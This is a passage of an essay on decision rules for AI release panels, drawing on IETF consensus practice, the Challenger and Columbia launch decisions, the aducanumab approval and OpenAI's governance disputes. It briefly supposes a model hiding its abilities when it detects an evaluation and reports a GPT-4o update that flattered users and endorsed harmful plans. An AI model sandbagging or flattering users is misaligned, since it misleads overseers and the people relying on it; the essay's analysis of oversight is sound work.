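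So the number of people on each side doesn't determine whether the group has consensus. Resnick imagines a hundred participants who support a protocol and a few who warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. But five experts could prevail over a hundred opponents who merely repeat an objection the experts have already answered. This rule protects the group from a company that recruits its sales staff to flood the mailing list.

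The chair can bring out the serious problems by asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" rather than "Is everyone OK with choice A?", which invites complaints about taste. In meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an option, which gives a rough idea of where to start the discussion without counting hands. Final decisions are supposed to happen on the mailing list, so people who missed the meeting can still object.

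Under the IETF's standing rules, anyone who thinks a group's chair made the wrong decision can appeal, and a technical error is always a valid ground. The appeal goes first to the chair, then to the area director who supervises the group, then the steering group, and finally the Internet Architecture Board. This process is slow, but a bad standard does little harm until companies build products on it. A released model can do harm on the first day, so a release panel would need to hear appeals before the launch.

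Resnick admits that the method often goes wrong. Some chairs treat the loudest hum as the winner. Some objectors get tired and give up, and the chair mistakes this for agreement. Other objectors trade, each dropping an objection to the other's proposal, which leaves both problems unsolved. The IETF's long dispute over video in web browsers ended in something like such a trade. The working group couldn't choose between the VP8 and H.264 formats, so its 2016 standard requires browsers to support both. This meant more work for browser makers but ensured that browsers could show each other's video.

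The method relies heavily on the chair's judgement, since only "sufficiently well-informed" responses count. During the IETF's review of the draft, Benoît Claise pointed out that a marketing person could be well informed about the feature they prefer. Claise thought the test should be whether someone has a well-argued objection that the group hasn't already addressed. This also seems a better test for a release panel, where the most junior person may have read the most transcripts.

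### A consent rule for one release

In the earlier example, the fifth member of a five-member panel objects because the filter that should block hacking requests fails in long conversations. The invented timetable below, in working days, shows how a consent rule might handle that objection. The model stays unreleased throughout.

| Day | Step | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Proposal | The product lead proposes a public release on the company's servers, with permission expiring after 30 days, and sends everyone the test results |
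| 3 | Clarifying and reaction rounds | Members send the chair written first opinions, then meet and take turns |
| 3 | Objection round | The security reviewer objects in writing that the filter let through 9 of 60 hacking requests in long conversations |
| 4 | Agreeing on a test | The reviewer and the product lead agree that the repaired filter must block hacking requests in 300 new long conversations without a failure |
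| 5–14 | Repair and test | Engineers fix the filter, and a separate team writes and runs the conversations |
| 15 | Deadline | If the filter passes, the panel holds a final objection round. If it fails, or the test isn't finished, the decision goes to the fallback decider |

The written objection should name the reviewer, the evidence, the harm they expect and the test result that would change their mind. Committing to a test makes it hard for either the reviewer or the product lead to invent a new standard afterwards. If they can't agree on a test by the end of day 4, an outside evaluator should choose one.

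The number of test conversations matters more than the panel might think. If the repaired filter still failed in 1 percent of conversations, it would get through 300 without a failure only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), but it would get through 30 without a failure 74 percent of the time. However, a filter that fails only once in a thousand conversations would still fail the 300-conversation test 26 percent of the time. The panel could allow a second attempt with new conversations, but should decide this before seeing the first result.

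The panel could also amend the proposal while it waits. Since the filter failed only in long conversations, the company might release the model to vetted customers and limit conversations to 20 messages. The reviewer would then have to say whether the objection still applied to this limited release.

Some objections can't yet be tested. If a reviewer suspects that the model hides its abilities when it detects an evaluation, no set of conversations will settle that in ten days. The rule should let such an objection go to the fallback decider with an explanation of why nobody can test it yet.

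The choice of fallback decider affects how both sides behave before the deadline. If the decider is a chief executive eager to launch, the supporters have little reason to fix the filter, since they can wait until day 15. If an unresolved objection always means a hold, the reviewer has a veto and little reason to compromise. A small committee of directors who don't manage the launch is probably better. They would receive the objection, the test results and the product lead's reply, and could approve the release, restrict it or continue the hold. The model would remain unreleased until they decided.

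### How people could game it

A member who wants to delay a release can raise a new objection each time the panel resolves the last one. If each objection takes ten working days to resolve, five in a row delay the release by ten weeks. Repeated blocking can also discourage people from taking part. The Foundation for Intentional Community's *Busting the Myth that Consensus-with-Unanimity Is Good for Communities* describes Green Meadow, a community that required unanimity. Members gave up making proposals, and attendance at business meetings fell from 25 or 30 people to eight or nine. A launch team facing repeated objections would probably start looking for ways around the panel.

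If members had to raise all their objections in the same round, the tests could run at the same time, which would prevent most of this delay. Later objections would need new evidence. The panel shouldn't punish members for objections that turn out to be wrong, because a member whose objections are always right is probably raising too few.

Members can also use objections as bargaining chips. Resnick's answer works here too. The chair should treat the filter problem as open until someone answers it, even if the person who raised it no longer wants to discuss it.

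A biased chair is more dangerous because the abuse looks like good procedure. The chair could rule that the filter problem isn't new because staff already use the model with the same filter. They could schedule the objection round for the week when the reviewer is away and count the absence as consent. They could also reword the objection, since Holacracy encourages facilitators to rephrase objections and relies on the objector to correct any mistake. But if the chair changes "the filter fails in long conversations" to "the filter fails after 200 messages", a nervous junior reviewer may not protest, and engineers may fix only the narrower problem.

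A chair can do a lot of damage under a consent rule. In the earlier example, the panel released only 0.17 percent of unsafe models. If the chair dismisses half of all objections, valid or not, the panel releases 7.8 percent of unsafe models (0.6⁵) and still holds back 41 percent of safe ones. A simple majority vote would make both errors less often, releasing 5.8 percent of unsafe models and holding back 5.8 percent of safe ones.

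The chair should therefore be able to return an objection only if it is incomplete, for example if it names no harm or gives no reason. The objector would then have a day to correct it. A chair who thinks a complete objection is wrong could tell the fallback decider, but the release would wait. Absent members should be able to object in writing or send a substitute. The panel should not treat silence from the person responsible for a major risk as consent.

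The company could also have someone outside the launch team check every six months whether any of the problems raised in the dismissed objections had occurred. If such problems occurred repeatedly, the board would have a good reason to replace the chair. This check works poorly for rare disasters, since a chair could wrongly dismiss many warnings before one of them came true.

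## Launch and approval decisions in spaceflight and medicine

AI companies seldom publish who objected to a release or how the company responded. After a shuttle breaks up or a drug approval causes a scandal, however, investigators can question the people involved and read their notes. Their findings show how decision rules work under pressure, but the reports are a biased sample because launches that engineers delay without good reason don't lead to such investigations.

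### The night before Challenger

On paper, NASA's launch procedure in 1986 came close to requiring unanimity to launch, and the default was to hold. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and three higher levels of managers then reviewed the mission.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and since 1982 NASA had listed them as a part whose failure could destroy the vehicle. After a flight damaged some seals in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it six times in a row. The two most senior managers in the launch chain, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

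On the afternoon of January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the next morning would be unusually cold. They presented their concerns to NASA by telephone that evening. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. The forecast for the O-rings was about 29°F.

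NASA's managers challenged the recommendation, arguing that hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so perhaps temperature didn't matter. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the used boosters, replied that the leak in the cold had been much worse, but he couldn't quantify the effect. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch and might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, another Marshall manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol still had a veto.

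Thiokol then asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted thirty minutes. About ten engineers and four managers were in the room. In Boisjoly's account, published by the Online Ethics Center, the most senior manager, Jerry Mason, began by saying quietly that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they realised nobody was listening.

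Mason told the Rogers Commission that by then he could see they would not reach a unanimous decision, so he polled only the other three Thiokol managers. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, the four managers agreed, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next day, killing its crew of seven.

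Mason changed the result by changing who voted. He later named two engineers who he thought supported the launch. Even counting both, only about six of the fourteen people in the room would have voted to launch, so a majority vote would probably have kept the recommendation against it, and a consent or unanimity rule certainly would have. An AI company that gives its safety team a veto should therefore specify who can withdraw an objection, and preferably require the agreement of the person who raised it.

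NASA's last question to the group was almost a consent round, but it failed to bring out the engineers' objections. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which re-examined the case after the second shuttle disaster, noted that Thiokol's engineers later described feeling intimidated by management's authority. They were also used to handing over their analysis and letting managers decide. If the chair had asked Boisjoly by name, he would probably have objected, since he testified that he never changed his mind.

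The disagreement didn't reach the top either. Half an hour after Thiokol's reversal, Mulloy talked to Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the O-ring issue, which he considered resolved at his own level. The Rogers Commission concluded that the launch was highly unlikely to have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Several of them said the same in testimony, though with the benefit of hindsight. But Marshall's director, William Lucas, told reporters that he did not view the process as flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*.

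### Proving it safe or proving it unsafe

Lund told the commission why he had reversed his position. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, he explained, but that evening it was trying to prove that they weren't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

Nobody could have proved before the Challenger launch that the seals would fail, because most of them held. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out to the engineer Roger Boisjoly that five of the joints had held despite the cold.

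The burden of proof favors one side in a jury room, and it can settle the decision by itself when the evidence is inconclusive. If everyone on a panel thinks there is a 10 percent chance of disaster, the panel will hold if it requires proof of safety and launch if it requires proof of danger. The default can change in this way while the evidence and the number of votes required stay the same. The panel may not notice the change, and Lund noticed it only several days later.

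Thiokol's managers admitted that they couldn't measure the effect of the cold, and relied instead on two arguments that the joint would seal. Tests suggested that an O-ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst previous case and still seal. If it failed, a second O-ring should seal the joint. Feynman doubted the first argument, because damage a third of the way to failure on one flight doesn't show that the next flight will stay below the limit. The second conflicted with NASA's own warning, in its list of critical parts, against counting on the backup seal.

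Waiting might also have done little harm. When Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, asked why they couldn't wait a day, Mason answered that they wouldn't have gained any more information, and Kutyna replied that the temperature would have been higher.

### Columbia and the silent safety staff

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit to check for damage. Managers asked them to show a "mandatory need" for the photographs, which was hard to do without seeing the wing. Columbia broke up on re-entry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had made its engineers prove the shuttle was unsafe, as it had before the Challenger accident, when it should have required proof that it was safe.

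No safety representative took part in the teleconference before Challenger's launch. During Columbia's flight, safety staff attended the important meetings but mostly listened and agreed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed this largely on their lack of independence. The shuttle programme paid for its own safety work and decided how much to buy. One official represented NASA headquarters, a space centre and the shuttle programme at the same time, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. After Challenger, NASA had created a headquarters safety office but never gave it the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended.

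The programme could also waive its own requirements. It tracked 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years.

The board recommended an independent engineering authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical requirements, decide which events counted as anomalies, verify that each launch was ready, and have the sole power to grant waivers. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived the O-ring constraint himself.

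An earlier task force had proposed a more direct veto, in which NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety office would each hold one of "three keys" to a launch. The board considered this imperfect, but agreed that independent safety staff should be able to stop launch preparations. One of the board's models was the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, whose leaders expect managers to look harder at a decision when nobody disagrees with it. The Navy had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, though that record must owe a lot to engineering and training as well as to the way leaders handle dissent.

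NASA responded by giving its chief engineer technical authority independent of the shuttle programme. According to BTW Media, an outside group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. A large piece of foam still broke off during that flight, in July 2005.

AI companies can repeat NASA's mistake even if nobody from the product division sits on the safety panel. If the product division funds the evaluation team, it can pay for fewer tests. If it can classify a worrying result as "expected behaviour", the panel may never hear about it.

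### Two no-gos on STS-121

Two senior officials put their opposition to the next mission, STS-121, in writing. Foam still covered metal fittings on the shuttle's fuel tank, and a new design had failed in wind-tunnel tests. Engineers classified the risk as "probable/catastrophic", meaning the foam would probably cause a disaster within about 100 flights. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that no shuttle had ever flown with a risk formally rated as unacceptable.

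Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, both signed as no-go for the launch of the shuttle Discovery. They added by hand that they did not object to the flight going ahead, because the foam threatened the vehicle and not the crew. If it damaged the shuttle, the astronauts could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the launch. He argued that the shuttles had to finish building the station before they retired in 2010, and accepted that another major accident would end the programme. Discovery took off on July 4, 2006, and returned safely.

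A weakness of the rescue plan was that the rescue shuttle would have had the same foam. O'Connor acknowledged that launching it would require a big discussion. He explained that a no-go would normally lead to a second review at a higher level. Griffin was that higher level, and he had attended the first review. This saved time, but it left O'Connor with no one to appeal to inside NASA. Griffin's presence could also have discouraged others from objecting.

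The disagreement was probably narrower than the headlines suggested. According to Spaceflight Now, shuttle manager John Shannon told reporters that engineers said, when asked, that they would change the foam design, but that almost everyone accepted the reasons for flying. O'Connor and Scolese also said in a joint statement published by NASA (2006) that they were confident the crew could return safely. Their handwritten notes resemble the recorded opposition of a Quaker who doesn't want to block a decision.

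The table applies each rule to Thiokol's full caucus and to the STS-121 review. The results are estimates because neither group held a full vote.

| Rule | Thiokol's caucus | STS-121 review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | Hold | Launch |
| Consent | Hold | Launch, since neither man pressed his objection |
| Unanimity to launch | Hold | Hold |
| Single executive | Launch, if Mason decides | Launch |

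Unanimity would have prevented the Challenger launch but also delayed a mission that came back safely. Consent gives the better result in both cases, but two cases are far too few to justify preferring it.

### What a safe return shows

Discovery's safe return is very weak evidence that Griffin was right, because it was almost as likely if the engineers were right. Suppose the engineers' rating of "probable" meant a 50 percent chance of disaster over 100 flights. The risk on each flight would then be about 0.7 percent, and Discovery would have had a 99.3 percent chance of avoiding this kind of disaster. If the true risk was only a tenth as large, its chance was 99.9 percent.

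NASA had previously overestimated how much successful flights showed about safety. Mulloy defended the Challenger launch by noting that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing criteria. But even with a 3 percent chance of disaster per launch, the shuttle would have had a 48 percent chance of completing 24 flights safely.

A disaster can also follow a reasonable decision. Criticism of the Challenger launch is mainly about the process, since Thiokol's managers overrode their engineers and NASA's managers didn't tell the people in charge about the objections. Griffin followed a much better process. He heard the objections from the officials who held them and gave his reasons publicly, though he may still have misjudged the risk.

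If an AI company releases a model over an objection and sees no harm in the first year, it should be careful about concluding that the objector was wrong. It would learn more by asking objectors and supporters to estimate the risk before each release, then comparing their estimates with the results of many releases.

### Dissent over Artemis II

NASA launched four astronauts towards the Moon on April 1, 2026, in an Orion capsule. Its heat shield was nearly identical to the one that had returned with unexpected damage from Artemis I, an uncrewed test in 2022. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) had listed that damage among problems posing significant risks to the crew.

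No signed no-go like O'Connor's from the Artemis II readiness reviews appears to have become public. The known disagreements came earlier, when two members of an independent review team initially opposed flying the heat shield as built. The team later agreed unanimously on every conclusion after arguing "sentence by sentence", according to *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision, NASA reviewer says agency is correct*. The depth of NASA's testing helped persuade them. Even so, one member, the former astronaut Danny Olivas, called it "a deviant heat shield" in a January interview quoted by KEYT. The team's unanimity alone did not show how uneasy some members had been.

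Charles Camarda, another former astronaut, spent months trying to get NASA's leaders to act on his warnings, AccuWeather reported. In January, after briefings and a half-day review with outside experts, NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, expressed "full confidence" in the heat shield (Berger, 2026, *Is Orion’s heat shield really safe?*). But according to *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, apparently Camarda's own account, Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final. If that is accurate, the critics got an explanation of the decision but no chance to influence it.

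### Aducanumab: overruling the advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks outside experts to vote on a new drug. Their vote is only advice, like a recommendation from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but they vote in public.

Biogen's drug aducanumab removes amyloid plaques, protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an early analysis predicted they would fail. With more data, one trial appeared to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, while the other still showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

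The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 under its "accelerated approval" procedure, which allows a drug that changes a biological marker if the change is reasonably likely to help patients. The agency relied on the reduction in plaques, although it had told the committee that it wasn't using plaques in this way. The advisers had voted on whether the drug worked, but the agency decided a different question with a lower standard of proof, and three advisers resigned.

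Other institutions then limited the effect of the FDA's decision to approve Biogen's drug aducanumab. The European Union's medicines regulator recommended against approval, and Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, covered it only for patients in clinical trials. Biogen later halved its initial price of $56,000 a year, but few patients ever took the drug. In 2022 a congressional investigation criticised the FDA's unusually close collaboration with Biogen. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would abandon aducanumab, and ended the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit.

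The drug may have helped some patients despite its commercial failure. Lecanemab, a later drug that also removes plaques, modestly slowed decline in a large trial, which partly supports the FDA's reasoning about plaques. Patients with a fatal disease and few treatments also had a lot to lose if the earlier drug was wrongly withheld. But about 40 percent of patients on the high dose of that drug had brain swelling or small bleeds, mostly without symptoms. Without the final trial, nobody can be sure whether the approval did more good than harm.

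The public vote didn't stop the FDA, but it showed insurers and doctors that the experts disagreed. A secret vote would have given them less reason to hesitate. An AI company could similarly publish its safety panel's vote and the exact question the panel answered. If executives later wanted to release the model on different grounds, the panel should vote again.

### How an AI release differs

NASA's engineers could measure temperatures and inspect damaged seals, but they had no test of a complete joint at 29°F. AI evaluators can run thousands of tests cheaply, but they don't know which users' requests will matter most, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. AI reviewers will therefore often have good reasons for concern that they can't quantify, as Boisjoly did. A company that requires a number before it will delay a model's release would dismiss many of these concerns.

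A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States without the FDA's permission. AI developers generally make their own release decisions, which puts them closer to NASA, which both wanted to launch and judged whether launching was safe. Outside evaluators don't fully remove this conflict of interest if the developer pays them. The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol reversed its advice against launching Challenger partly to accommodate NASA, a major customer.

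Some space missions must launch within a particular window because of the positions of planets or spacecraft. An AI model's deadline comes from competitors, customers or the company's own announcement, so a short delay is physically easy and gives engineers time to run more tests. A company can also release a model in stages, which isn't possible with a crewed rocket launch.

Astronauts and patients accept some of the risk themselves, provided that someone tells them about it. NASA failed to warn Challenger's crew, who heard that the cold was not a problem. Most people a dangerous AI model could harm would have no part in the decision to release it. Griffin could defend launching STS-121 by arguing that he was risking a shuttle and the future of its programme, while the crew had a way to survive. An AI executive can make a similar argument when the risk is lost revenue or an embarrassing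 product failure, but not when the model could help someone attack a hospital.

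## AI releases and board decisions that went wrong

No commission has investigated an AI release as closely as the Rogers Commission investigated Challenger. Much of the best evidence comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now owns a competitor. Former executives and directors testified under oath in the spring of 2026. But the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so it never decided whose account was right.

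### Going around the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. According to Microsoft, the board was supposed to review, before first release, any model that crossed agreed capability thresholds. Neither company appears to have published how the board's members voted.

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing, which used an early version of GPT-4, on users in India before the safety board had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disclosed the test in the New York Times (Roose, 2024). Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After investigating, it confirmed Kokotajlo's account and said the board had later approved the tests. Companies rarely admit such things unless they are true, so the basic facts are solid. Nobody has identified the person at Microsoft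 who started the test.

Semafor found complaints about Microsoft's chatbot posted on a company forum during the test period, including one from a user it had called "irrelevant and doomed". Kokotajlo heard that the safety board learned of such reports and did nothing to stop a wider launch. After that launch, in February 2023, the chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

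Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the India test wasn't a huge risk in itself but set a poor precedent for more powerful models, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

OpenAI's directors, who oversaw the company through its nonprofit, didn't hear about the India test from the chief executive, Sam Altman. One director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it when an employee took her aside after a meeting. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI.

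The directors also learned about ChatGPT late. Toner said on a podcast that they found out about its launch on Twitter, Silicon UK reported. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for one of Musk's companies, testified that the board was extremely concerned about the lack of communication. Two later directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, replied in *The Economist* in 2024 that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a fair answer about the risk, but it doesn't explain why nobody told the directors.

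The second case involving the safety board came in 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the board. She answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth, as Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). McCauley testified that the model was GPT-4 Turbo. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, whose account didn't match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory.

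An OpenAI representative called the matter "not a big deal". According to DW, Altman said at the trial that he believed he was honest and trustworthy, and replied "I do not think so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business.

Murati now runs a rival AI company, so her account calls for some caution. But she gave it under oath, and a message Kwon wrote at the time supports her main point, that the lawyers hadn't given the exemption. The message doesn't establish whether Altman deceived her or misunderstood the lawyers. Peters, in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, called Altman's statement a lie, which goes further than the evidence.

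Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert paid by Musk's side, testified that if this was true, directors couldn't accept it even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. Murati's account contradicts the lawyer's claim, so the case is better called a near miss. Reports of her deposition also differ. Khaleej Times has her saying that Altman was "creating chaos", while Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) attributes the chaos to Musk.

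In both cases the threat to the review came before anyone on the safety board could vote. Suppose a five-member board using majority rule approves 5.8 percent of the unsafe models it reviews, as in the earlier example, but product teams release one model in five without its review. The company then releases 24.6 percent of its unsafe models. Requiring unanimity would reduce this only to 20 percent, and the board would hold back more than half of all safe models. Keeping majority rule but reducing the bypasses to one model in fifty would lower the figure to 7.7 percent.

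A company could prevent most bypasses by having its deployment software block a new model until the safety board enters its approval. It could also require its lawyers to confirm any claimed exemption by writing to the board directly. Murati's check worked, but another executive might have taken Altman's word.

### Four directors against the company

OpenAI's rules let a majority of the nonprofit's directors dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 the board had six directors: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, removed Brockman from the board and made Murati interim chief executive. The only reason they gave publicly was that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with them, as Robison reported in *Sam Altman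 is out as OpenAI CEO* (2023).

Toner testified that there was no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. McCauley testified that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them. A part-time board that can't trust its chief executive has few other ways to learn what the company is doing.

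Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had offered little justification, Quartz (2026) reported.

Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the dismissal only moments before it happened. The investment firm Thrive Capital suspended a deal that would have let many employees sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and signalled that the deal would go ahead if Altman returned. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back and the directors resigned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

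The directors had meanwhile replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Late on Tuesday, they agreed to bring Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat on a new board with Taylor and Summers, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up theirs.

The directors never lost a vote, and even after Sutskever changed sides, the outsiders held three of the four remaining seats and could have insisted on their decision. On Friday they were choosing between Altman and another chief executive, but by Monday keeping Altman out would probably have meant losing most of the company's staff. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Murati said the company had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

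Under veto-player theory, the dismissal needed several agreements that the nonprofit's rules didn't mention. Microsoft had to keep supplying computing power and not hire the staff away, enough researchers had to stay, and somebody had to be willing to run the company. The directors had secured none of these agreements before they acted.

The directors could easily have misjudged how much support they had. They may have taken Murati's complaints about Altman as support for a dismissal she didn't want. She had given Sutskever material for his memo, but she testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. Someone can report a manager's faults and still want to keep him, although Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought the trial exhibits mostly confused her story.

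Everyone could see who had signed the staff's letter, colleagues called some of those who hesitated, and many signers stood to make money from the suspended share sale. But employees had good reasons to sign even without pressure, because the directors had given them only one vague sentence about candour and the company appeared to be collapsing.

The directors kept their plans secret rather than consulting more widely, partly because they expected Altman to mobilise his allies, which he did within hours of finding out. A board in this position has to choose between surprising the people whose support it needs and warning the person it wants to remove. The directors could at least have prepared their reasons for publication and chosen an interim chief executive who had read and agreed with them.

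The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the findings, trust had broken down and the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but his conduct didn't require it, and concerns about product safety had not caused the decision. TechCrunch, by contrast, describes the India test as one of the red flags behind it. Both may be partly right if the danger of the test troubled the directors less than Altman's failure to tell them about it. OpenAI never published a full report, and people involved in the review said that WilmerHale delivered its findings orally, so outsiders can't check the evidence behind them.

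Altman has described what happened as a failure of governance. In a 2024 podcast, he said that the board had the legal power to fire him but that this hadn't quite worked in practice. In court, Musk's lawyer played a clip from a 2024 podcast, and California Insider interpreted Altman's remarks as an acknowledgment that he effectively controlled the board.

A stricter voting rule wouldn't have helped the directors who removed Altman. They were four of the board's six members, exactly two-thirds, so they would also have won under a common supermajority rule. A unanimity rule would have kept Altman in place and avoided the crisis, since he and Brockman could each have blocked the decision. But a board has no control over chief executives who can veto their own dismissal.

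Holding back a model should be easier than removing a popular chief executive, because a delay of a few weeks doesn't threaten anyone's job. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had met no pushback when it delayed releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the company's restructuring. Holding a model back for six months shortly before OpenAI sold shares to the public would be harder. The directors who would have to insist on that delay are also less independent of the company than they appear. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business it controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's assessment.

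### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on May 13, 2024. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, like the current one, left release decisions to the company's leadership after an advisory review. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that staff had completed the tests for severe risks in a single week, under pressure to meet the launch date. One employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

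OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, though the launch had been stressful. An unnamed representative agreed that the schedule had been tight but said a week was enough to finish the tests. The company was nevertheless rethinking how it ran the tests.

The complaints came from anonymous employees, but OpenAI's side confirmed the short schedule, so that part is reliable. There is much less evidence that the rush led OpenAI to release a model it should have held back. In August, OpenAI published ratings that put GPT-4o at borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other categories. The framework allowed release at those levels, but the ratings came from the same tests that staff had rushed.

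A short test limits what any panel can find out, whatever its voting rule. If testers run too few conversations to encounter a rare failure, as in the earlier filter example, five careful reviewers will usually all agree that they have seen no problem. Requiring a minimum amount of testing before anyone could announce a release date would have protected the GPT-4o team better than another vote in launch week.

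### The update that felt slightly off

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans or delusions. The company withdrew the update within days. Altman admitted that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", according to a caption in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025).

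OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of the decision the following month. Before an update, staff ran automated tests, experienced testers talked to the model, and a small share of users tried it. The automated tests looked good and users seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy. It chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. In that account, OpenAI doesn't identify who made it.

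The company's account is good evidence because it describes the company's own mistake, although the company chose which details to include. The people who decided had a reasonable argument at the time, since hundreds of ordinary users are usually a better guide to an update than a few experts who can't explain what bothers them.

People tend to enjoy agreement, so users would rate the model higher the more it flattered them. Testing it on ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The expert testers had the only independent evidence, but they could not block the release.

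A unanimity rule that included those testers would probably have held back the update. A consent rule might not have, because a strict facilitator would have rejected "it feels off" as an objection for not identifying a harm. Under majority with veto, which did well in the Bonn experiment, the testers would probably have voted no without using their vetoes, and the result would have depended on how many others shared their unease.

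Unanimity would block many harmless routine updates, though. If five testers each independently dislike one harmless update in ten, 41 percent of harmless updates will be blocked by at least one of them. A better rule for a hosted model would let any uneasy tester delay an update by a few days while someone looks for the cause. In this case, a tester would probably have found the cause quickly by asking the model to judge a series of bad ideas. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when its evidence is qualitative.

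### Meta's approved chatbot rules

Everyone who was asked approved Meta's written rules for its chatbots. In August 2025, Reuters reported that these rules, an internal document of more than 200 pages, allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, among other things. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, and so had its chief ethicist.

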